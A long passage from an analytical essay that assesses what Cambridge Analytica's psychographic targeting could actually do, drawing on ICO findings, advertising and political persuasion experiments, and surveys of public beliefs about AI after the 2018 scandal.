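Both objections are somewhat weaker than they sound. Kennedy's campaign could not estimate an individual's personality from thousands of likes, so something had changed by 2016, even if it mattered less than Nix claimed. And a method does not have to make everybody think alike to matter in an election as close as 2016's. Karpf's objection holds up better because it depends on the firm's refusal to show results for its own claim, not on how persuadable people are.

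### Who gained from a powerful machine

Durusau also wondered whether Scout's authors were trying "to drum up more business for Cambridge Analytica". He had no evidence of this, but an article warning that a company can control voters is close to an advertisement for that company.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, later coined the word **criti-hype** for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology's power but treats them as reasons to fear it rather than buy it. Vice's journalists interviewed Vinsel for the podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* and introduced criti-hype as "a kind of techno doomerism" that they were "often fond of" at Motherboard, the site that had brought the Das Magazin story to English-speaking readers.

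Nix had the most obvious reason to want people to believe the firm's technology was powerful. Grassegger and Krogerus reported that after Trump's victory the firm was presenting its success at conferences across Europe, and that Nix spoke of enquiries from Switzerland, Germany and Australia. The firm was also preparing to sell to commercial advertisers. Reports that it had a weapon recommended it to potential clients, and it could still deny the most embarrassing details.

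The people who warned about Cambridge Analytica's technology also benefited if it seemed powerful. Wylie's confession mattered far more if he had helped to build a psychological warfare tool than if he had helped to build a mediocre mailing list. Kosinski denied responsibility by saying "I did not build the bomb", which still left readers believing that there was a bomb and that his research had revealed it. Horvath went on to lead a group whose mission, according to CXOTalk, is to protect democracies and markets from information warfare. The versions of Polonski's essay on the World Economic Forum and Oxford sites recommended two AI start-ups that offered more ethical tools, so their warning about AI also promoted other AI products.

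None of this proves bad faith. Scientists who think their findings are dangerous ought to warn people, and a whistleblower will naturally describe what he saw as important. But almost everyone with inside knowledge or a platform had some reason to prefer the story that the software was powerful. Those who benefited from calling it ordinary were mainly people trying to avoid blame, such as Kogan and the firm's spokespeople, and few readers were inclined to believe them.

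Critics accused of criti-hype can fairly reply that they were right about the data. Fifteen months before the scandal broke, Grassegger and Krogerus described Kogan's secret dealings with SCL and reported that his company had probably used Facebook likes. Cambridge Analytica denied using Facebook data, but regulators later confirmed that the data had been harvested. People could treat the harvesting as a scandal without believing Nix's claims about what the firm could do.

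The critics might go further and argue that exaggeration got the abuse noticed. The Guardian's report of December 2015 did not mention weaponized AI, and few people paid attention. In March 2018 the same harvesting, now linked to Trump's victory and a psychological weapon, was front-page news. The argument is hard to dismiss, but the 2018 story also had a whistleblower, undercover film and a president who had benefited, any of which might have been enough to draw attention.

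The exaggeration also drew attention away from a harm that had certainly happened. Millions of people had lost control of their data through an ordinary feature of Facebook, but much of the coverage was about a machine influencing their minds, which may not have happened. Vinsel made a related complaint in 2024 about researchers who publicly denounce the harms of technology. In the summary that the National Education Policy Center republished as *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objects that they prefer to study the newest hyped technologies, which few people use yet, over those already hurting people. The coverage of Cambridge Analytica partly fits that pattern.

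### What the counts show

A few striking headlines may not be typical of the coverage as a whole. The communication researcher Dennis Nguyen collected 5,423 articles about AI or big data published between 2010 and 2021 in the New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. He used a dictionary of key terms to count how many articles mentioned each of four risks (*How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, 2023). The risk closest to voter manipulation was "information disorder", his category for misinformation and fake news.

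| Risk mentioned | Articles on AI | Articles on big data |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or privacy invasion | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Data bias or discrimination | 20.4% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 17.3% | 16.8% |
| Information disorder | 8.3% | 4.9% |

(The big data percentages use 1,561 articles, slightly fewer than the 1,606 in the sample. With all 1,606, the figure for surveillance is 29.6%.)

Taken at face value, the table suggests that the AI propaganda machine was a minor theme, and that journalists covering AI and big data worried more about surveillance. Articles on AI mentioned surveillance more than twice as often as information disorder, and in articles on big data the ratio was about six to one.

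The figures are less conclusive than that because of how the sample was built. An article entered the sample only if "AI" or "big data" appeared in its headline or at least three times in its text. Many reports on Cambridge Analytica would have failed that test because they were about Facebook, data or Trump. The Guardian, which did more than any other paper to expose the firm, supplied 271 of the 5,423 articles, or 5%. The New York Times and Wired supplied 91%.

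The dictionary may also have put the story in the wrong category. It treated "fake news" and "misinformation" as signs of information disorder, and "surveillance" and "privacy invasion" as signs of privacy concerns. An article about a firm that profiles voters to manipulate them could easily contain only the second pair. Nguyen's closer reading of 400 articles supports this suspicion. Articles about privacy were often vague about how ordinary users suffered, and the most concrete harms they named were usually manipulation on social media and targeted advertising. The surveillance figures therefore probably include some of the fear of persuasion. Nguyen also observed that articles on information disorder often said little about whether fake news affected voters.

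Testing whether the scandal itself changed anything requires comparing coverage before and after March 2018. *‘Algorithmic Bias’ through the Media Lens* (Oyarzun Peralta, 2019), a working paper from the London School of Economics, does this with 187 online articles on bias in algorithms, published in the first five months of 2018 by seven mainstream British outlets and six technology publications.

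The share of articles taking a negative view of algorithms was 54% before the scandal and 52% afterwards. Cambridge Analytica came up in 30% of the later mainstream articles and 20% of the later technology ones. Mainstream outlets published 50 articles on the subject, up from 26, and the share with a positive view fell from 35% to 16%. Among articles that acknowledged a problem with bias, the share discussing government regulation rose from 31% to 44%. Journalists seem to have written about algorithms more often and turned more readily to politicians, without becoming more critical.

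But the study is about bias, and the main accusation against Cambridge Analytica was that its algorithm worked too well. Few people thought it was unfair to particular groups. An article about the firm's power over voters would have been in the sample only if it also used the word "bias", so the finding of no abrupt change can't be extended to beliefs about what AI can do. The periods are also only two and a half months long, and the first has just 26 mainstream articles, so a few more or fewer would shift the percentages noticeably. The two people coding the test articles agreed on their tone only 74% of the time.

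In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) analysed 836 articles in English and 826 in Spanish, and concluded that AI had replaced big data as the dominant idea in technology news since 2018, especially after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Writers had compared big data to natural resources and disasters, as in "the new oil" or "data deluge", whereas they compared AI to a human mind. Paganoni and Becerra describe Cambridge Analytica as a pivotal moment that tied big data to surveillance in the public's mind. They suggest that businesses may have switched to "AI" partly to distance themselves from a term that privacy scandals had tainted.

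Their data cannot test whether the scandal damaged the label "big data" and helped to sell "AI". The English articles begin in October 2019 and the Spanish ones in December 2020, so there is nothing from before the scandal to compare them with, and we cannot tell from an article why a company changed its vocabulary. Nguyen's timeline also suggests that the change began before the scandal. Interest in big data was high between 2010 and 2013, and attention then moved to AI as machine learning improved, several years before most people had heard of Cambridge Analytica. Scout and the magazine writers who followed it in 2017 were using a word that was already becoming fashionable.

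All three studies count articles, so they give a short item that few people opened the same weight as *The Data That Turned the World Upside Down*. They also do not record whether journalists presented a system's power as a fact, a company's claim or a matter of doubt, which is the distinction that matters most here. Surveys would be needed to learn what readers came to believe.

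## 2017 to 2023: what investigators and experiments found the methods could do

Reporters who covered Cambridge Analytica in 2017 could only repeat what the firm, its former staff or its rivals told them about its software. In March 2018 the ICO searched the firm's offices and took away its computers. By then psychologists and political scientists had also begun to publish experiments on the kind of advertising the firm sold.

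### What the firm had

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reported the technical findings in a letter to Parliament dated 2 October 2020. Her investigators had examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. They used the files, code, contracts and emails to reconstruct how the firm had processed people's data. They mainly wanted to learn whether someone could repeat the method and what risk that would pose to the people in the files, and did not try to measure its effect on voters.

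The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO had no complete inventory to compare this with, but it found evidence of these holdings, among others, as of September 2015:

| Type of data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
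| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

The advertised figures imply a database of at least 1.15 trillion entries. The holdings in the table come to about 405 billion, roughly a third of that, and none of the files covered more than 160 million people. A voter who appeared in all of them would have had about 4,100 data points, and one who appeared only in the first two would have had about 550. The ICO concluded that the claim "may have been an exaggeration". That wording is mild, although the ICO's list was incomplete and the real total could be higher.

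The personality data, ten data points on each of 30 million people, makes up less than a tenth of one percent of the entries in the table.

The firm also seems to have lacked the data to make better scores. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, Kogan (2018) said that SCL never received all the likes his app had collected. He said it got the finished personality scores and, in 2015, information on whether people had liked any of about 500 pages it had chosen, which came to about 4% of each friend's likes. The ICO gave a similar figure of 570 likes. It also found that in 2015 the firm was discussing whether to repeat Kogan's survey to train its own models.

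SCL's data scientists used free, open-source libraries such as "scikit", which contain ready-made algorithms for finding patterns and making predictions. They tried many models and settings on each dataset and kept the combination that predicted best. The ICO observed that this was standard practice in data science and saw no proprietary technology in it. Free libraries can produce excellent predictions if the data are good, so this finding weakens Nix's claim to a unique technology more than it casts doubt on the quality of the scores.

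The ICO also described how the firm used the likes to predict how partisan people were. Some of these likes, such as "Re-elect President Obama in 2012", "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association", had little to do with hidden psychology. The firm extended the predictions to everyone in its database, then grouped similar people together as possible audiences for advertisements. Apart from the source of the data, this was much like what Obama's analysts had done in 2008.

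### How good the scores were

The firm's models had some success in predicting the attributes of people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". This is a common problem called overfitting. Suppose that three of the most neurotic people in a survey happen to like the same brand of mustard. A flexible enough model will learn that liking the mustard indicates neuroticism, which fits the survey but produces wrong predictions about other people. The Cambridge researchers had guarded against this by testing their model on people it had not seen. The ICO did not measure the drop in accuracy, so its conclusion is an expert judgement. But it also found internal messages in which staff doubted the work's accuracy or reliability and worried about the gap between the work and what the firm was telling outsiders.

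Kogan told MPs he estimated that his scores were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. His written evidence did not explain what counted as right. If the traits were independent and he was equally likely to be right about each, these figures imply that he got each one right 40% to 43% of the time, because 0.40⁵ is about 1% and 0.57⁵ is about 6%. He cannot have been sorting people into two halves, because guessing would then have been right 50% of the time. If he was sorting them into thirds, where guessing is right 33% of the time, his results are about what a correlation of 0.3 would give. The 2013 Cambridge study had found correlations of that size for three of the five traits. So Kogan's scores may have been about as good as the published method allowed, and "highly inaccurate" may be a fair description of the method itself.

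His other comparison sounds worse than it is. Kogan said that the scores beat random guessing, but that simply rating every person as average on all five traits would have come closer to the truth. Put the real scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Guessing 0 for everybody then gives an average squared error of 1. If the predicted scores are as spread out as the real ones and correlate with them at r, then:

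average squared error = 2(1 − r)

When predicted scores vary as much as real ones and correlate with them at r = 0.3, their mean squared error is 1.4 times that of guessing "average" for everyone. The ratio stays above 1 for any correlation below 0.5. The scores still carry some information about who is more neurotic than whom, which is what a campaign needs, even though they would put only about 60% of people in the correct half.

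Kogan told MPs that the idea of making the scores very accurate with more data was "pretty silly", the Guernsey Press reported. Two months later he told American senators there was "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign (Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*). Both times he argued that Facebook's own advertising tools would have served SCL better than his profiles. His numbers, at least, are consistent with research that Kosinski and Stillwell published before the scandal gave anyone a reason to play down the method.

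Ted Cruz's campaign, one of the firm's clients, also checked its predictions. It stopped using the firm's data after finding that more than half the Oklahoma voters identified as Cruz supporters backed other candidates, according to The Nation's *What Netflix’s ‘Great Hack’ Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica*. The predictions could still have been better than chance. Cruz won the Oklahoma primary with about 34% of the vote, so a list on which 45% of people supported him would have been mostly wrong but better than a random one. The campaign's complaint does show that the firm had promised much more than a modest improvement on chance.

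### Whether the Trump campaign used them

In March 2017, the firm's executives admitted to the New York Times that they had not used psychographics in the Trump campaign. Few people remembered this when the scandal broke a year later. Morris (2018) repeated the admission in *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* at the height of public anger at Facebook, and pointed out that much of the anger assumed the stolen data had influenced the election.

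The Times article, by Nicholas Confessore and Danny Hakim, also drew on a dozen Republican consultants and former Trump aides, as well as the firm's current and former employees. In the passage quoted by The Democratic Strategist, they called the firm's ability to exploit personality profiles exaggerated. BuzzFeed News had interviewed 13 insiders for *The Truth About The Trump Data Team*. They suggested that the Trump campaign had not used the psychological approach and that the firm had never provided evidence that it worked. All 13 insisted on anonymity, and some worked for rival consultancies. BuzzFeed News saw the affair as part of consultants' usual contest for credit after a win.

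Briant's *Three Explanatory Essays Giving Context and Analysis to Submitted Evidence* gives a less clear-cut account, drawing on interviews with two of the firm's executives. Molly Schweickert denied that it had used Big Five tests in the US election. But Brittany Kaiser, its director of business development, said that survey answers went into the database and some fed its models, so that in general "everything was used in everything", though not to the extent some people had imagined. Both executives could have been telling the truth if a personality score was one of hundreds of variables in a model of who would vote.

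The ICO could not trace Kogan's data to any specific campaign, although it suspected that some of it was used in the 2016 presidential race. It also found signs that the firm had applied models based on predicted personality traits to data from the Republican National Committee. This fits badly with the executives' concession, although the ICO did not link the work to Trump.

It was firmer about Brexit, finding that the firm's early enquiries about the referendum had amounted to a limited analysis of the UK Independence Party's membership data for the campaign group Leave.EU. There was some evidence that SCL and Kogan's company had intended in 2014 to target British voters in the same way as Americans, but they don't seem to have done so.

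### Beauty products, crosswords and Facebook's algorithm

Whether advertisements like the firm's worked is a question for experiments, and the ones most favourable to its case appeared in November 2017.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported on three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by their likes but not by their personality, so for each end of a trait, the researchers picked ten likes whose fans had scored especially high or low on the myPersonality questionnaire. They targeted fans of "Stargate" as introverts and fans of "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

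The first campaign sold beauty products to women. The researchers wrote advertisements for extraverts and for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The second campaign used the same design for a crossword app, with openness in place of extraversion. The third promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average, and compared the company's usual slogan ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day.

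| Campaign | What the researchers counted | Matched advertisement, per 100,000 people | Comparison advertisement, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Purchases | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | Installations | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Installations | 374 | 324 |

Matching advertisements to personality raised purchases of beauty products by 54%, or about five more customers for every 100,000 women, but did not change how many people clicked on the beauty advertisements. In the crossword campaign, almost all the gain in installations came from people low in openness. Because each person's inclusion in an audience depended on a single like, Matz and colleagues thought fuller profiles would do better. They also noted that they had compared people at the extremes of each trait, so the effect on people in between remained uncertain.

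Kogan cited the work to the Senate as proof that digital advertising is weak, since fewer than 1% of people had clicked and fewer than 5% of those who clicked had bought anything. His figures covered only the beauty campaign. In the crossword campaign, 44% of the people who clicked installed the app.

The choice of comparison matters more than the size of the gains. The beauty product and crossword campaigns compared tailored advertisements with ones designed for the opposite personality, which no sensible campaign would send. Only the puzzle game campaign used a general advertisement for comparison, and there the researchers gave one message to a whole audience instead of sorting individuals. That campaign's 15% gain in installations was the smallest of the three gains.

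Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study advertising and online experiments, raised a more basic objection in a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the study. Facebook's software looks for the people in an advertiser's chosen audience who are most likely to respond, rather than showing the advertisement to a random sample. It may find different people for each advertisement, so a difference in sales between two advertisements can come from who saw them.

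Suppose, for example, that two advertisements are equally persuasive, and that 20 in every 100,000 older women and 10 in every 100,000 younger women who see either one will buy. If Facebook's software shows the first to a group of women of whom 70% are older, and the second to a group of whom 30% are older, the first sells to 17 people per 100,000 and the second to 13. The first seems to work 31% better, although the second would have sold just as well to the same audience.

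In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that the algorithms were highly unlikely to explain these results. The argument has some merit, because the delivery software would have had to favour the matched advertisement for both extraverts and introverts, and the beauty and crossword results held when the researchers adjusted for age. But the researchers could adjust only for characteristics they could see, and Facebook's software had access to many more.

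Later work has made the objection harder to dismiss. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a platform's own tests of competing advertisements do not isolate the effect of the message, because the platform may show each advertisement to different kinds of people. It calls this problem "divergent delivery" and demonstrates it in a real test on a platform. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) nevertheless advises advertisers to keep using such tests if they only want to know which advertisement will do best on the same platform under the same settings. A shop can follow that advice without knowing whether its sales came from the wording or from Facebook's choice of audience. The distinction matters for the claim that personality profiles give power over people, because if Facebook's choice of audience produced the results, the profiles were unnecessary.

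### From sales to votes

Political campaigns also get much less feedback on their targeting than shops do, because nobody can see how a particular person voted. David Rand, one of the researchers behind a 2023 study of political targeting, told MIT News that Facebook can see whether somebody bought a widget and use that to keep improving its targeting.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments in which real campaigns had mailed, telephoned, visited or advertised to randomly chosen voters, and added nine new experiments on doorstep canvassing. Its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Opposing campaigns cannot have cancelled out an effect, because they would not have known which voters were in the control group.

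Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they reached people months before the vote, but the effect faded by election day. They also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who might switch. Finding those voters took large experiments early in the campaign, much like the ones Obama's analysts had run. Kalla and Broockman contrasted this approach with simply applying "much-ballyhooed 'big data'". They had less evidence on television and online advertising, but their best guess for the effect of those ads was also zero.

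Their conclusion is weakest for Cruz, the one presidential candidate for whom Nix consistently claimed to have used personality profiling. He was running in a primary, where voters can't simply follow their party, and contact did have meaningful effects in primaries. Good targeting could therefore have helped him, but the only evidence that the firm's targeting did is still his rise in the polls.

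Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential race (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). For 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed randomly chosen Americans one or two of the advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo, and then asked their views. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Participants watched the whole advertisement and answered questions immediately, so the experiments probably overstate the effect on someone who scrolls past it a week before voting.

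A test outside surveys had a similar result. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran online advertisements that received more than 1.1 million views, and found a small change in precinct-level Democratic vote share.

### What targeting adds

A small average could still hide large effects on particular people, and microtargeting depends on this. If a campaign has two advertisements, A and B, the benefit of sending each voter the better one is:

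gain from targeting = average of each voter's better effect − average effect of the better single advertisement

Suppose that half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans. Advertisement A moves Democrats by three points and Republicans by one, while advertisement B moves both by two. Showing everyone the same advertisement, whether A or B, has an average effect of two points. Targeting, by sending A to Democrats and B to Republicans, raises the average to two and a half. But if A beats B in both parties, targeting gains nothing, no matter how detailed the data are.

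Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences and found little. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded about equally, and attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones. The evidence for this uniformity is a little weaker than they first reported. One test estimated the probability of seeing this much variation in voting intentions if every advertisement had the same effect on everyone. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects that probability from 0.96 to 0.0961. The corrected figure is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the paper's conclusions stand, but it isn't the very strong evidence of uniformity that 0.96 would have been. The study also didn't sort people by personality.

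The 2023 study that Rand worked on, by Ben Tappin and colleagues, directly measured the gain from targeting, and was close to the experiment that Cambridge Analytica would have needed to run to prove its claims. In the first stage, more than 23,000 Americans either watched one of many video advertisements about a policy or read only basic information about it. The policies were a bill on immigration and citizenship and a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a machine learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. In the second stage, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to see the model's choice for them, the best single advertisement from the first stage, a random advertisement, or only the basic information.

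Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, could make the advertising 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding more characteristics, up to four, brought no further benefit. A likely reason is that each extra characteristic divides the people in the first stage into smaller groups, which makes it harder to tell the best advertisement for a group from one that did well by luck. The characteristics were party, ideology, age and moral values, so the researchers were testing a form of psychographics, though not the Big Five.

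The 70% gain is relative to a small effect. If an advertisement wins over 70 people in every 10,000, a 70% improvement adds 49. The gain also differed a good deal between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a different campaign situation. Rand said that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". A campaign that wants to target by party can often find it in the voter registration file, without harvesting Facebook data.

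Fewer studies have tested personality targeting in politics. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found in four studies that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the style suited their personality. The researchers estimated that matching would lead 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an advertisement above the middle of the scale. They called the effects small but argued that they could add up across an electorate. The ratings are a weak measure of political influence, because calling an advertisement persuasive is much easier than changing one's vote. Results with AI-written messages are mixed. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics did no better than its best untailored ones.

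### What remains in the firm's critics' favour

One good argument that Cambridge Analytica may have mattered is that small effects can decide close elections. Alexander Coppock himself said that the effects he measured could decide a close race (*Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020)). Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes. If targeting by party added 49 votes for every 10,000 people reached, a campaign would need to reach about 2.2 million people to gain that many votes, or about half that number if every vote came from the opponent. A presidential campaign could do that. This calculation assumes that the 0.7-point estimate was real and that the effect lasted until election day. It also relies on the gain from targeting by party, which any competent consultant could have offered. Still, it shows that small effects can do harm.

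The argument is stronger for less prominent contests. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* describes research by Vavreck and two co-authors on television advertising between 2000 and 2018. The research found that effects were significantly larger in races below the presidential level, though still small. Cambridge Analytica worked on several such races in 2014.

Discouraging people from voting is also a different aim from persuading them, and a study that finds no effect on one is weak evidence about the other. A campaign can gain by keeping its opponent's supporters at home, though each one who stays home moves the margin by one vote, while a convert moves it by two. In 2020 Channel 4 News reported that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting in 2016.

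The largest relevant experiment suggests that this, too, is hard to do with online advertising. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million programme of anti-Trump advertising in five battleground states in 2020. Over eight months the average voter in the treatment group received 754 advertisements. The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Voting rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The fall was within the margin of error, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The sponsors were trying to change people's minds about Trump, so the experiment did not test advertising designed to keep a particular group at home or false information about when or where to vote.

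Some of the evidence about 2016 is also missing. When Alexander Nix certified to Facebook in April 2017 that the firm had deleted Kogan's data, his staff were running scripts to erase a database called "kogan_import" and backup files. The ICO arrived almost a year later and found only excerpts of the data. Some of the devices it seized were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The ICO's failure to find out how the firm used the data in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the firm did not use it.

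Investigators also shared less than they might have. The US Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 2020 that it could not obtain the firm's communications, which the British authorities had seized. In January 2021, Denham told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the senators had never contacted her office for them. When MPs asked whether Facebook had audited the firm's servers as promised, she would answer only in private, because her office had an unpublished agreement with the company. MPs also asked why the ICO had sent them a letter instead of the final report it had promised. She said that the letter was extensive and that three earlier reports had covered the rest.

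Many people took the ICO's letter to have cleared the firm. Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, complained that supporters of Brexit had used the finding about the referendum to suggest that nobody had done anything wrong. Ian Lucas, who had sat on the committee that investigated the affair, was right that the letter was narrow and did not clear the firm. The ICO had confirmed that the firm combined Kogan's Facebook data with its own, had prosecuted SCL Elections, and noted that Nix was disqualified from running companies for seven years. But Lucas overstated the ICO's findings when he wrote that it had "finally confirmed" that unlawfully obtained Facebook data had supported Trump's election. The ICO had said only that it suspected this.

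## 2018 to 2026: what the public came to believe about AI

By October 2020, when the ICO reported that Cambridge Analytica had used familiar methods and free software, journalists had been describing the firm's work as mass manipulation for almost four years. Some scholars have assumed that this coverage changed how people see AI. *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) lists the scandal among the events that can shape public discussion of AI's risks, and repeats the claim that the firm manipulated voters' emotions over Brexit. But its evidence was a survey of 1,015 international students about being managed by AI, which could not test whether the coverage had changed people's views.

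No survey seems to have asked the same question about AI's abilities before and after March 2018. Researchers would need such a survey to show that the scandal changed what people believed AI could do.

### The missing baseline

The study closest in design is *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, which surveyed 380 Facebook users before and after Facebook's breach notification became public. Facebook had set up a website where people could check whether the breach had affected them, so the researchers could compare victims with other users. However, the study examined how people react to losing their data, not AI.

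Other surveys began after the story broke, so they can show whether feelings faded but not what people thought before it. Shipman and Marshall's *Ownership, Privacy, and Control in the Wake of Cambridge Analytica* compared attitudes in April 2018 with attitudes in February 2019, and Consumer Reports' *Social Media Survey* (2019) repeated a survey from May 2018.

A few polls about AI predate the scandal. In 2017 the European Union's Eurobarometer survey found that 88% of people in member states agreed that robots and AI "require careful management". The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put the same statement to Americans in June 2018, and 82% agreed (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Since so many Europeans already held this view before most of them had heard of Cambridge Analytica, the scandal had little room to increase their caution.

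American support for AI does not seem to have collapsed either. A Morning Consult poll in 2017 found 51% in favour of continuing AI research and 31% against. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it and 28% took neither side. The questions differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but supporters outnumbered opponents by a similar ratio both times.

### What worried Americans in June 2018

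Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018, about a month after Cambridge Analytica announced its closure. Each person considered five problems, chosen at random from a list of 13 that AI might cause. They estimated how likely each problem was to affect many people within ten years, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

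The four problems that ranked highest on both measures were AI-assisted surveillance, the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content online, AI-enhanced cyber attacks, and data privacy. People thought a second group of problems, which included unemployment, biased hiring, an arms race with China, and AI systems that act against their users' values, was about 7% less likely. They rated bias in criminal justice and critical failures of AI systems about 5% less likely than the second group.

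Three of the top four problems could have come from the coverage of Cambridge Analytica, and Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media had widely covered all four at the time. The timing is only weak evidence of a link, because there is no earlier ranking to compare with. The fourth problem, cyber attacks, had nothing to do with the firm. The ratings also differed little between problems, with all 13 averaging between "somewhat important" and "very important". People's age made more difference than the problem they were rating. About 85% of Americans over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

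The question about fake content also covered only whether AI would be used to spread it, not whether the content would change anyone's mind. A person could rate the problem as likely and important while believing that hardly anyone is fooled by such content.

People rated more distant risks as less important. They rated critical AI failures, described as accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity or more, below AI acting against its users' values, for which the example was a machine physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe thought people were probably giving lower importance ratings to events they considered unlikely. In a separate exercise, people rated harm from AI among the lowest of 15 global risks for both likelihood and impact.

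In a 2018 survey of Americans, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human. Asked about the effects of such machines, 12% expected them to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. These percentages may not mean much, because the same people's estimates implied that about eight of the survey's 15 global risks would happen within ten years. Still, Americans were prepared to believe that AI would soon be able to do almost anything, and no reporter had attributed abilities like that to Cambridge Analytica.

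### Facebook and the things people call AI

Distrust of Facebook is the clearest example of an attitude that could have come from the scandal. More than four in ten Americans had no confidence in the company to develop AI, while 44% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in "tech companies" in general. People rated Facebook the least trustworthy organisation in the survey.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) also describes a pilot survey from July 2017, eight months before the scandal, in which people already had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in the other organisations. The pilot used workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, while the main survey used a sample matched to the adult population. The scandal may have deepened distrust of Facebook, but the two samples are too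 different to measure by how much.

The researchers found no sign that the distrust turned into hostility towards AI. People's trust in the various organisations to develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported developing it.

One reason may be that people did not think of Facebook's software as AI. Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents ten products, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked which ones used AI. Most people picked virtual assistants (63%), driverless cars (56%) and autonomous drones (54%), but most did not pick Facebook's photo tagging, Google Search or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. Zhang and Dafoe found from response times that some people were just clicking through the survey. Even so, three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, the typical American does not seem to have thought of Facebook's algorithms as AI.

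### Whether people thought the algorithms worked

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came closer to measuring beliefs about what AI can do. For *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018), it surveyed 4,594 American adults between 29 May and 11 June 2018. Respondents read about four kinds of program that judge people, then said separately whether each would do its job well and whether it would be fair.

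| Program | Would be effective | Would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance score built from many kinds of behaviour | 54% | 32% |
| Risk score for prisoners seeking parole | 49% | 50% |
| Screening of job applicants' résumés | 47% | 43% |
| Analysis of videos of job interviews | 39% | 33% |

The finance score resembles what Cambridge Analytica sold, since it combines data about people's behaviour and characteristics to decide what to offer them. It had the largest gap between the two answers, 22 points. Many people evidently thought it would work but disliked it anyway, so a survey that measures only disapproval is weak evidence of what people believe AI can do.

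The video analysis program came closest to reading personality, because it compared candidates' characteristics and behaviour with those of successful employees. Only 39% of respondents thought it would be good at finding successful hires. Among those who found it unacceptable, one in five said it would not work or was flawed in some general way. If the coverage of Cambridge Analytica had convinced Americans that computers could see into people's minds, more of them would probably have expected this program to work.

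Three quarters of social media users were comfortable with sites using their data to recommend events, but only 37% accepted its use to deliver messages from political campaigns. The data could be identical in both cases, so the difference cannot come from a belief about what algorithms can learn from it. It could come from a belief that political messages are more dangerous, or from a feeling that politics is none of Facebook's business.

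### Eight countries in 2019

In July 2019 researchers mostly employed by Google surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 2021). Most of those who had heard of AI expected it to matter, and only 1% thought it would have little effect on society. Across the eight countries, 52% expected to have less privacy because of AI, and 23% expected more. Similar shares expected AI to destroy jobs and to create them. But 56% thought AI would improve healthcare, and only 12% thought it would make healthcare worse.

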